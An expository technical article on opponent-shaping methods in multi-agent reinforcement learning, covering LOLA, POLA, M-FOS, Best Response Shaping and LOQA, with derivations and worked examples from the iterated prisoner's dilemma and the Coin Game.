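# Opponent shaping through Q-values and advantages: Best Response Shaping, LOQA and Advantage Alignment

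## What problem do these methods address?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to collect reward in a shared environment. These methods train an agent to choose its behaviour partly for the effect on another player, which has its own interests and may still be learning. Researchers call this other player the opponent, although in most of the games they study both players gain if they cooperate.

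In a *social dilemma*, each player does better by acting selfishly, but if both do, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Ordinary reinforcement learning, applied to each player separately, is very likely to end in that outcome. To address this problem, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. To their knowledge, it was the first method that aims to shape the learning of other agents. Best Response Shaping, LOQA and Advantage Alignment came later, from a largely overlapping group at the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila. They keep LOLA's aim but change how the agent works out its influence on the opponent.

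### Returns, Q-values and advantages

The setting is a *Markov game*. At each step $t$, the game is in state $s_t$, the agent (player 1) picks an action $a_t$, and the opponent (player 2) picks an action $b_t$. Each player $i$ receives a reward $r^i(s_t,a_t,b_t)$, and a transition rule $P$ draws the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state and both actions. A *policy* $\pi^1(a|s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its parameters $\theta^1$ are the weights of a neural network or, in small games, a short table of numbers. The opponent has a policy $\pi^2$ with parameters $\theta^2$.

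One play of the game produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of states and actions. If $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, the trajectory's probability is a product:

$$\Pr(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t\ge 0}\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\,\pi^2(b_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,b_t).$$

The agent's *discounted return* on that trajectory is

$$R^1(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r^1(s_t,a_t,b_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.96$ a reward ten steps away counts for about two thirds of an immediate one. The value $V^1$ is the average of this return over all the trajectories that the two policies can produce.

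The *Q-value* is the expected discounted return after particular actions in a particular state. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, write it for a pair of actions, one by each player:

$$Q^1(s,a,b)=r^1(s,a,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^1(s')\right].$$

$Q^1(s,a,b)$ is the agent's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, when the agent plays $a$ and the opponent plays $b$ in state $s$. Averaging over the opponent's possible actions gives $Q^1(s,a)$, the value of the agent's action alone. The *advantage*, $A^1(s,a,b)=Q^1(s,a,b)-V^1(s)$, compares the value of the pair of actions with the average value in the same state. It is positive when the pair is better for the agent than its usual play from that state.

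Learning consists of moving $\theta^1$ in the direction that raises $V^1$. The value is an average over trajectories, and in the product above only the factors $\pi^1(a_t|s_t)$ contain $\theta^1$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1=\mathbb{E}\left[R^1(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

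This is the *REINFORCE* estimator, the basic form of the *policy gradient*. The agent can compute it from recorded games, with no derivative of the rules or the rewards. In practice programmers replace the full return with $A^1_t$, the advantage at step $t$, which leaves the average unchanged and cuts the noise:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t A^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

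Put plainly: play the game, make the actions that turned out better than usual more likely, and make the others less likely.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The standard test case has two actions, cooperate and defect. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) uses the same payoffs as Foerster's group. Each cell lists the agent's reward first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
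|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With these payoffs, a player's reward is −1, plus 1 if that player defects, minus 2 if the other player defects. In a single round, defecting therefore earns a player 1 more whatever the other does. Two players who follow this reasoning both defect and get −2 each, when they could have got −1 each by cooperating.

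In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. In the simplest version, each player remembers only the last round, so there are five states: the start and the four combinations of the two previous moves. A policy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for each state. The best-known strategy, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Robert Axelrod's tournaments made it famous.

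Against tit-for-tat, cooperation pays if the future matters enough, and the structure of the payoffs makes it easy to find out how much. Let $d_t$ be 1 if a player defects at step $t$ and 0 if not. Tit-for-tat defects at step $t+1$ exactly when $d_t=1$. Each defection therefore earns 1 now and costs 2 one step later, and over an endless game the player's return is

$$-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+(1-2\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t d_t .$$

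If $\gamma$ is above 1/2, every defection lowers the total, so constant cooperation is a best response: no other policy earns more. At exactly 1/2 all policies tie, and below it constant defection wins. With the value of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, constant cooperation returns −25 against tit-for-tat and constant defection returns −48. (In a game of known, fixed length the last defection is free, because no punishment can follow it.)

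*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) treats a pair of tit-for-tat players as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, write that it is not one, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. The formula shows that it is an equilibrium when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, because two tit-for-tat players never defect and so each already earns the most possible against tit-for-tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich do have a point about accidents. If one player defects by mistake, the other would earn more by continuing to cooperate than by retaliating, because retaliation sets off the next round of punishment. This loss to the player who retaliates matters a good deal for learning.

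### Why selfish learners defect and generous ones get exploited

A *naive learner* follows the policy gradient above and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. A toy calculation (not one from the papers) makes the consequence visible. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $p$ after the opponent has cooperated and with probability $q$ after the opponent has defected, while the opponent cooperates with the same probability $y$ at every step. Over a long game without discounting, the agent's average reward per step is

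$$-2+2y-py-q(1-y).$$

Lowering $p$ or $q$ never hurts, whatever $y$ is. An agent that takes $y$ as given will therefore drift towards defecting in both situations.

The opponent's average reward in the same game is $-2+2q+\left(2(p-q)-1\right)y$, so the opponent gains from cooperating more only when $p-q$ is larger than 1/2, meaning the agent is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Policies that start out random have $p$ roughly equal to $q$, so the opponent also does better by defecting. Both players learn to defect, and neither then collects any experience in which reciprocity would have increased its reward. Reciprocating benefits the agent only through a later change in $y$, which the naive learner's gradient leaves out.

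Experiments support this. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners with exact gradients averaged −1.98 per step over 50 training runs, close to the −2 of pure mutual defection. The same table lists their probability of playing tit-for-tat as 20.8 per cent. That cannot mean that a fifth of the runs settled into cooperation, because the average return would then have been close to −1.8. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports the learned policies, averaged over 20 runs with payoffs equivalent to those above. Its naive learners cooperated 2 per cent of the time in the first round and only 19 per cent of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. Naive learners could keep playing tit-for-tat if they started close enough to it, but they never reached it from near-random policies.

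Training both players on the sum of their rewards is an obvious remedy, and it removes the conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't teach them whom to cooperate with. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds 2 to the other's reward, so cooperating raises the sum by 1 whatever the other player does. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that players trained this way always cooperate, which is inadequate if the goal is reciprocity. Against a constant defector, such a player gets −3 every step while the defector gets 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma by this weakness, as a game in which someone can always exploit a player who is committed to cooperating.

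Their own solution was to build reciprocity by hand. They train one policy on the summed reward and another on selfish reward, then write a rule for switching between them. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and tracks how much its partner has gained by defecting, which it estimates either with a learned Q-function or by simulating further play. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for $k$ turns, with $k$ large enough that the partner loses more than it gained by defecting. This suits their intended case, a single game against an unknown partner. But the agent does not discover reciprocity itself, which Foerster and colleagues see as a limit on how far the idea generalises.

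### The Coin Game

Lerer and Peysakhovich also introduced the Coin Game, which most of the later papers use as their second test. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid, three squares by three in most of the versions discussed here. There is always one coin on the board, either red or blue, and a player collects it by stepping onto its square. The player who takes a coin gets 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

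Cooperating and defecting here each take a sequence of moves rather than a single action, and a policy has to learn those sequences. It also needs memory, because the current state of the grid doesn't show who took which coin earlier. The agents in these papers therefore mostly use recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step.

The size of the penalty differs between papers. Foerster and colleagues set it at 2 points, as do Zhao and colleagues and Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Duque and colleagues state a penalty of 3, without comment where they give the rules, which could be a slip or a real change. If red and blue coins are equally common and both players grab everything, each coin gives one player 1 point and, half the time, takes the penalty from the other. On average, the pair breaks even with a penalty of 2 and loses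 half a point per coin with a penalty of 3. Two perfect cooperators never trigger the penalty and so score the same under either rule, but scores involving defectors need care when compared across papers.

In the Coin Game, Foerster's group draws each new coin's colour at random, while Zhao's group alternates the colours and puts the best cooperative score at 1/3 of a point per step. Zhao's group reports that the original LOLA code had a bug that gave every tie to the red player, which they say makes the first published Coin Game results impossible to reproduce.

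### The agent's influence on the opponent's return

To learn reciprocity, as opposed to having someone write it in, an agent needs a way of calculating its influence. The starting point is already in the trajectory formula. The opponent's value $V^2$ is an average of $R^2(\tau)$ over trajectories, and the probability of each trajectory contains the agent's policy $\pi^1$. Change $\theta^1$ and the opponent's expected return changes with it. The argument that gave REINFORCE then works for the other player's return too:

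$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^2=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2(s_t,a_t,b_t)\sum_{k\le t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k|s_k)\right].$$

Each reward the opponent receives counts for or against the agent's actions up to that moment. Later actions cannot have caused the reward, so their contributions average to zero.

In the LOQA paper, Aghajohari and colleagues give this formula with the players' roles swapped, differentiating the agent's return with respect to the opponent's parameters, and their inner sum runs only over $k<t$. It should also include $k=t$, as the corresponding sum in the LOLA paper does. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the sum over $k<t$ has no terms and gives a gradient of zero, even though the agent's defection lowers the opponent's payoff by 2 points in that round.

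With this gradient, an agent can work out how to make the opponent better or worse off. But the agent's own return depends on how the opponent behaves as a result, which the agent still can't predict. Opponent shaping methods therefore have to either assume how the opponent reacts or learn it.

### LOLA, POLA and M-FOS

LOLA fills it by assuming that the opponent is a naive learner about to take one gradient step. The agent does not maximise its value against the opponent as it stands now. It maximises

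$$V^1\left(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2\right),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

its value after the imagined step, where $\eta$ is the opponent's assumed learning rate. The agent's parameters now appear twice: once directly, and once inside $\Delta\theta^2$, because what the opponent would learn depends on how the agent plays. LOLA differentiates through both, which brings in second derivatives of the opponent's value.

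The toy game above shows the effect of this. When $p$, $q$ and $y$ all start at 1/2, the opponent's imagined step moves $y$ by $\eta\left(2(p-q)-1\right)$. Substituting the new $y$ into the agent's average reward and differentiating gives a slope of $-\tfrac12+5\eta$ with respect to $p$ and $-\tfrac12-5\eta$ with respect to $q$. A naive learner has $\eta=0$ and lowers both. Once $\eta$ exceeds 0.1, the agent raises $p$ and lowers $q$, so it begins to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. Zhao and colleagues describe the same pattern in the real algorithm, saying that when policies start near random and $\eta$ is large enough, LOLA's updates always lead towards cooperating if and only if the opponent just cooperated.

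Two LOLA learners with exact gradients earned an average reward of −1.06 per step in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, close to the reward for full cooperation. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, subject to the caveat about the bug, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. The LOLA agents' share fell to around 60 per cent when each agent had to estimate its opponent's parameters from the opponent's behaviour instead of having direct access to them.

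Critics object to how LOLA models the opponent's next learning step. When both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner, an inconsistency that *COLA* (2022) sets out to remove. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores a term that the original derivation left out of the gradient, and attributes LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead because they assume the opponent will give way. Lu and colleagues add that LOLA is short-sighted because it anticipates only the next one or few steps of a long learning process. Critics also object to the amount of computation LOLA requires.

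Zhao and colleagues proposed POLA, or proximal LOLA, to fix a different fault. LOLA takes gradient steps in parameter space, and two networks that behave identically can have very different parameters, so the same starting behaviour can lead to different results. A POLA agent instead looks for the policy with the highest return after the opponent's response, minus a penalty for how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the old one's, and it assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. In the ideal version, policies that behave the same before an update also behave the same after it, provided each optimisation has a single best solution. The practical version approximates this with many small gradient steps per update. With neural-network policies in the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA learners cooperated after mutual cooperation 41 per cent of the time and POLA learners 99 per cent.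 However, POLA learners punished defection fairly mildly, cooperating again 45 per cent of the time after cooperating with a defector.

M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping) drops the imagined gradient step. Lu and colleagues set up a second game on top of the first, in which one move is an entire episode of the original game. The state of this *meta-game* consists of both players' current policies or, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes, of past trajectories where those represent the policies well enough. The action is the agent's policy for the next episode, and the reward is that episode's return. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the meta-game then learns from experience how the opponent's learning responds. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes this as separating the task of shaping from that of playing. Against a naive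 learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a step and the naive learner −2.14, which is less than the −2 that the naive learner could have secured by always defecting. Two M-FOS agents that trained first against naive learners and then against each other averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues decline to compare Best Response Shaping with M-FOS because M-FOS learns a rule for changing policy from one episode to the next, while they wanted a single policy against which even a best-responding opponent would choose to cooperate.

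## How does Best Response Shaping train an agent against an opponent that adapts to it?

LOLA and POLA train an agent against an opponent that takes one or a few learning steps. An opponent that optimises for longer may find weaknesses that this training didn't expose. For example, Aghajohari and colleagues found that in the Coin Game, an opponent searching for its best reply to POLA agents earned more by sometimes taking their coins than by always cooperating. Looking further ahead is impractical because the agent has to differentiate through every step it anticipates, and an opponent that is a complex neural network may need many steps.

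Best Response Shaping (BRS) trains the agent against an opponent that already plays approximately the best response to the agent's current policy, leaving out the opponent's intermediate learning steps.

### The best response to the best response

This sets up two nested problems. Given the agent's parameters $\theta^1$, the opponent's best response is

$$\theta^{2*}(\theta^1)=\arg\max_{\theta^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta^1,\theta^2}\left[R^2(\tau)\right],$$

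and the agent looks for the parameters that earn it the most against that response:

$$\theta^{1*}=\arg\max_{\theta^1}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta^1,\,\theta^{2*}(\theta^1)}\left[R^1(\tau)\right].$$

Because $\theta^{2*}$ depends on $\theta^1$, the agent can't evaluate a change in its policy without working out how the opponent's reply would change. An agent that always cooperates gets −3 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, since the best response to it is to defect every time. If the agent starts to retaliate, the best response shifts towards cooperation and the agent's score goes up. Retaliation is therefore in the agent's interest, which it never is for a naive learner.

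Economists call this arrangement a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower who knows it chooses the best reply. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, give the example of a leader who commits to tit-for-tat and so induces the follower to cooperate. In their comparison, opponent-shaping methods let the other player learn only a little between the agent's updates, and aim to predict and exploit that learning. Stackelberg methods look for strategies that perform well however much the other player adapts. By this standard, BRS has the objective of a Stackelberg method, although it grew out of work on LOLA.

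*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites the general two-player result that a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players move at once. This result concerns only the leader's payoff. The nested objective does not require the leader to leave the follower a fair share, and BRS agents take advantage of this.

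The obvious way to solve the nested problem is to train a new opponent for every update of the agent. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) did roughly this. In its repeated two-player games, the outer player made 10,000 updates, and before each one a freshly initialised opponent took 50 learning steps against it. To determine how its policy affected that learning, the outer player either differentiated through all 50 steps or repeated the opponent's training against 256 slightly altered versions of itself. Aghajohari and colleagues consider neither option scalable.

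### The detective

BRS replaces the repeated training with a single neural network, the *detective*. It takes the state of the game and a description of the agent's policy, and outputs a probability for each action, written $\pi^2(b|s,\pi^1)$. The detective learns to reply to any agent from its description, so it does not need more training whenever the agent changes, as an ordinary opponent would. After training, the designers discard the detective and keep the agent.

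One iteration of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw an earlier version of the agent from the agent replay buffer and add random noise to its parameters. Let the detective play against it, and update the detective to raise the detective's own return.
2. Let the current agent play against the detective, and update the agent to raise the agent's return.
3. Let the agent play against itself, and update it again with the self-play term described below.
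4. Store the new agent in the buffer.

In the Coin Game, the buffer held the last 512 agents, and the noise had a variance of 0.01. Both are meant to expose the detective to a variety of agents. A detective that only ever met one agent could ignore the description and memorise a good reply. It would then give the agent no information about how a different policy would change the reply, which the agent needs in order to learn. In practice, the buffer mattered less than this reasoning suggests. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed both the buffer and the noise, average results in the Coin Game stayed close to those of the full method, though they varied more between runs. Perhaps the agent changes enough during training to supply the variety itself, but with three runs per version the comparison is rough.

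The description of the agent's policy can't simply be a list of its network weights, which would be long and hard to interpret. The detective instead learns about the agent by asking how it would behave, a mechanism that the paper calls *question answering*. Suppose the game is in state $s$. For each action $A$ open to the detective, the program simulates a few continuations of the game in which a stand-in player takes $A$ now and then moves at random, while the agent follows its own policy. The stand-in's average return is

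$$\delta_A(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R^{r}(\tau)\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;b_t=A\right],$$

where $R^r$ is the return of the random player. The detective receives one such estimate per action. In the Coin Game the estimates came from 16 simulated continuations of four steps, the smallest number and the shortest length among the settings that the authors' search covered.

The toy agent from the previous section, which cooperates with probability $p$ after cooperation and $q$ after defection, shows what these numbers capture. If the stand-in defects now, it gains 1 immediately. It also lowers the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by $p-q$, which costs it $2(p-q)$. Its later moves are random either way, so nothing else differs, and without discounting

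$$\delta_C-\delta_D=2(p-q)-1.$$

This expression also determined whether the opponent gained from cooperating in the earlier toy game. It equals +1 for tit-for-tat and −1 for an agent that ignores the other player's actions, so the detective can distinguish a reciprocating agent from an indifferent one by comparing two numbers.

Short simulations can miss delayed responses. If an agent waited ten steps before punishing a theft, a four-step simulation would show the theft going unpunished. Random play may also fail to trigger responses that a competent player would trigger. The detective's memory of the game so far may help, but the detective's description of what the agent would do next covers only the few simulated steps.

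In the LOQA paper, Aghajohari and colleagues call that method strongly inspired by BRS; it too estimates the opponent's returns and differentiates them.

### The agent's update

In the REINFORCE derivation, only the agent's own action probabilities depended on $\theta^1$. Against the detective, the probabilities of the opponent's actions depend on $\theta^1$ as well, because the agent's policy is one of the detective's inputs. Taking the logarithm of the trajectory's probability and differentiating now leaves two terms for each step:

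$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1=\mathbb{E}\left[R^1(\tau)\sum_t\Big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)+\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^2(b_t|s_t,\pi^1)\Big)\right].$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary policy gradient. The right-hand term, the shaping term, changes the agent's policy so that the detective becomes more likely to repeat actions that went well for the agent.

If the detective cooperated in a game that earned the agent a high return, the shaping term pushes the agent's policy towards making the detective's cooperation more probable. The agent can only do this through the detective's inputs, by raising $\delta_C$ relative to $\delta_D$. In the toy game that means raising $p$ and lowering $q$, which moves the agent towards tit-for-tat. Best Response Shaping differentiates the simulated returns using DiCE, a technique for writing sampled returns so that automatic differentiation gives the correct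 policy gradient.

Without the shaping term, the agent would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning against an opponent that instantly plays a best response, which Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove can fail to converge. In their framework, the leader's learning problem has to include how the follower arrives at its response. They show that this is possible whenever the follower learns about the leader only by asking what it would do in particular situations, as the detective does through question answering. This doesn't prove that BRS converges, because its detective is an approximation that changes throughout training.

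In the Coin Game, Best Response Shaping also departs from the formula by giving each of the two terms its own optimiser, the routine that converts a gradient into a parameter change. BRS agents are trained with Adam, which rescales each gradient according to its recent size. Because the two terms are rescaled separately, the combined update can point in a different direction from the one the derivation gives.

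### Tree search in the prisoner's dilemma

For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues used a simpler opponent with no neural network or question answering. Their game lasted six rounds without discounting, and the agent saw only the previous round's moves. With two actions per round, the opponent has 64 possible sequences of moves, so a program can try them all. The program samples the agent's reply at each of the 63 points in the resulting tree and picks the sequence with the highest return for the opponent. The agent receives whatever it earned along that path.

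To learn from this outcome, the agent has to adjust the probabilities of all its sampled replies, including those on paths the opponent rejected. Against a tit-for-tat agent, the opponent cooperates until the last round because the search shows that the agent would punish defection. That punishment never happens on the chosen path, so if the agent learned only from that path, it would get no credit for the threat that kept the opponent cooperating.

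The tree search finds an exact best response when the agent's policy is deterministic. When the policy is random, the search gives the opponent an unrealistic advantage by revealing the outcome of each random choice before the opponent picks its moves.

Across ten runs, agents trained against this opponent with the self-play term learned tit-for-tat. This result supports the nested objective but doesn't test the detective. The evidence for the detective comes from the Coin Game.

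### The self-play term

Besides playing the detective or the tree search, the agent trains in a game against itself, in which it follows the gradient of

$$J^1(\theta,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta}\left[R^1(\tau)\right],$$

where both players use the same parameters $\theta$. The authors prove that in a symmetric game this amounts to self-play with a shared reward. A symmetric game is one in which swapping the players changes nothing except who receives which reward.

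The proof is short. Write $J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ and $J^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for the two players' expected returns. If both use the same policy and the starting states favour neither, every trajectory is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which the players have swapped places. The expected returns are therefore equal, and each is half of the total:

$$J^1(\theta,\theta)=\tfrac12\left[J^1(\theta,\theta)+J^2(\theta,\theta)\right].$$

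A change in $\theta$ affects both players' policies, so the derivative has a part for each:

$$\nabla_\theta J^1(\theta,\theta)=\tfrac12\Big[\nabla_{\theta^1}(J^1+J^2)+\nabla_{\theta^2}(J^1+J^2)\Big]_{\theta^1=\theta^2=\theta}.$$

The right-hand side is half the combined gradient of two players who both maximise the summed reward. In a zero-sum game that sum is always zero, so the term is also zero.

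The result depends on differentiating through both copies of the agent. If the agent treated its copy as fixed, it would follow only $\nabla_{\theta^1}J^1$, the gradient of the naive learner, which leads to mutual defection. Differentiating through both copies amounts to assuming that the other player will make the same decision as the agent. The proof doesn't apply to asymmetric games, where a designer who wanted the same effect would have to share the rewards explicitly.

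Training on a shared reward alone produces players that cooperate unconditionally, as the previous section explained. The totals for the six-round game, calculated here from the payoffs, show why the combination produces different behavior.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's total against a best-responding opponent | Agent's total against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | −18 | −6 |
| Always Defect | −12 | −12 |
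| Tit-for-tat | −8 | −6 |
| Tit-for-tat with an opening defection | −7 | −12 |

Tit-for-tat gets −8 rather than −6 against the best response because the opponent can defect in the last round without being punished. Always Cooperate does as well as tit-for-tat against itself but very badly against a best response. If the agent defects first and then plays tit-for-tat, it gains 1 point in the first round against the best response, and the opponent still has an incentive to cooperate until the last round. Against a copy of itself, the opening defection leads to mutual retaliation for the rest of the game. Training against a best-responding opponent therefore rules out unconditional cooperation, and the self-play term penalizes the opening defection.

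### Extortion without self-play

Without the self-play term, the agents learned the strategy expected from the table. In the six-round game, they defected first and then copied the opponent, which the paper calls *cynic tit-for-tat*. When exact, differentiable returns replaced the tree search, the agents learned a harsher policy resembling *zero-determinant extortion*.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered these strategies. A zero-determinant strategy enforces a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. It is extortionate if the relation favours the player who imposes it. Let $P$ be the payoff for mutual defection, −2 here, and let $\bar r^1$ and $\bar r^2$ be the players' average scores. An extortioner in the agent's position enforces

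$$\bar r^1-P=\chi\,(\bar r^2-P),\qquad \chi>1,$$

so that whatever the opponent gains over mutual defection, the agent gains $\chi$ times as much.

If the opponent always cooperates and the agent defects in a fraction $f$ of the rounds, the agent averages $-1+f$ a round and the opponent averages $-1-2f$. Substituting these into the relation with $\chi=3$ gives $f=2/7$, so the agent gets about −0.71 a round and the opponent about −1.57. The opponent would do better against an agent that always cooperated, but −1.57 is still better than the −2 of mutual defection. The opponent can't gain by resisting, because under the enforced relation anything it does to lower the agent's score also lowers its own. Press and Dyson conclude that the best response for a player that adapts to improve its own score is to give in.

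Cynic tit-for-tat is milder than extortion. The formulas in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) place ordinary tit-for-tat at the boundary $\chi=1$, where both players get the same average payoff. The cynical version differs only in its first move, and the average payoffs are still equal over an endless game. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it gains one extra point once, whereas an extortioner keeps gaining extra points. Extortion also requires the agent to randomise after mutual cooperation. The tree search opponent has access to the outcome of each random choice in advance, which may explain why extortion didn't appear against it.

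*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the strict definition requires a precise algebraic relation between the probabilities of cooperating. A trained network will satisfy this relation only approximately, so the word "resembling" is necessary.

Other work suggests that extortion comes from the objective rather than from the details of BRS. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that took a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply to M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS came close to zero-determinant extortion and averaged −0.71 a round, which happens to be the figure calculated above for $\chi=3$. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, all the shaping methods tested against an ordinary reinforcement learner in the prisoner's dilemma learned extortion-like policies.

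In the Coin Game, BRS agents trained without self-play earned high returns against the search-based opponent, which did considerably worse than it had against ordinary BRS agents. The agents trained without self-play also exploited Always Cooperate and didn't cooperate with copies of themselves. Extortioners do badly against each other in the prisoner's dilemma because they never cooperate after a round in which both players defected, so two of them that reach mutual defection stay there.

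Aghajohari and colleagues hypothesised that the best response to a best response would retaliate against defection, giving a rational opponent a reason to cooperate. The ablation supports this, but it also shows that such an agent takes more than an equal share when it can. The self-play term makes the full method fair and enables its agents to cooperate with each other. The researchers added this term because they wanted cooperative agents, and a purely selfish leader would not need it.

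### Limits and cost

Best Response Shaping reports experiments with only two players and describes an extension to more as non-trivial. It suggests treating all the other players as one combined detective but doesn't test this. Such a detective would assume that the other players act as a coalition pursuing a common return, rather than each responding in their own interest.

Best Response Shaping also warns that earlier versions of the agent may not be varied enough to train a good detective in more complex games. The agent learns only from the responses that the detective predicts. If the detective has never trained against an agent that punishes in some new way, it may not recognise the punishment, and the agent then has no incentive to develop it. A real opponent could also find a weakness that the detective missed, which is the problem BRS is meant to solve.

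Each Coin Game run took 48 hours on half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The prisoner's dilemma experiment took about an hour on an A100.

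## How does LOQA shape an opponent through its Q-values?

Best Response Shaping uses a trained detective to predict how an opponent would respond to the agent. LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) replaces the detective with a formula. Aghajohari and colleagues assume that the opponent favours actions with high Q-values, and they calculate each action's probability from the Q-values alone. The agent's policy affects the opponent's returns, which changes the opponent's Q-values and therefore these probabilities. The agent can calculate the size of this effect by differentiating.

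### The softmax assumption

LOQA models the opponent's policy as

$$\hat\pi^2(b|s)=\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

Here $Q^2(s,b)$ is the opponent's Q-value for $b$ when both players carry on with their current policies. The exponential makes every probability positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. This function is the *softmax*. (The LOQA paper also describes the probabilities as proportional to the Q-values themselves. The authors can't mean that literally, because when all the returns are negative, as they usually are in the prisoner's dilemma, the worst action would come out as the most likely.)

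In *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness*, the slides for their conference talk, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) give the example of an opponent whose four actions have Q-values of 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.2. The formula gives the action worth 2.0 a probability of 63 per cent. If the agent changes its policy so that this action is worth only 1.5, the probability drops to 51 per cent. The other actions become more likely, although their Q-values haven't changed.

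The slides present the softmax as an approximation to the policy the opponent will learn, since an opponent that improves its return will play its best action more often. The paper instead assumes that the opponent already samples its actions this way, and compares this assumption to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The slides' version is easier to defend because the opponent in LOQA's experiments is usually a copy or an earlier version of the agent, whose network outputs action probabilities directly, without computing a softmax over Q-values. The formula may therefore describe the opponent's current play badly but still get the direction of its learning right.

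LOLA predicts that direction with an imagined gradient step. According to the slides, the step has to be large to have much effect, but one large step approximates how a neural network learns very poorly. LOQA's softmax avoids this problem because it contains no learning step.

However, the formula doesn't set how strongly the opponent prefers better actions, so this depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten would make the modelled opponent far more certain to pick its best action, although the players' incentives would be the same. Duque and colleagues later multiplied the Q-values by a coefficient that sets the strength of this preference explicitly.

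### One step in the prisoner's dilemma

Take again the toy agent that cooperates with probability $p$ after the opponent has cooperated and $q$ after it has defected, and suppose the opponent's later moves don't depend on what happens now. The opponent's two Q-values then differ by the same amount as the detective's two inputs did in Best Response Shaping, except that $\gamma$ now discounts the next round:

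$$Q^2(s,D)-Q^2(s,C)=1-2\gamma(p-q).$$

With two actions, the softmax depends only on this difference. The figures below use $\gamma=0.96$.

| Agent's policy | $p$ | $q$ | $Q^2(s,D)-Q^2(s,C)$ | Modelled probability that the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the opponent's moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Retaliates more often | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 60% |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | −0.92 | 28% |

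Between the top two rows, the agent's chance of defecting after the opponent defects rises from 50 to 80 per cent. This lowers the opponent's Q-value for defecting by $2\times0.96\times0.3\approx0.58$ and leaves its Q-value for cooperating unchanged. The modelled opponent's chance of defecting then falls from 73 to 60 per cent.

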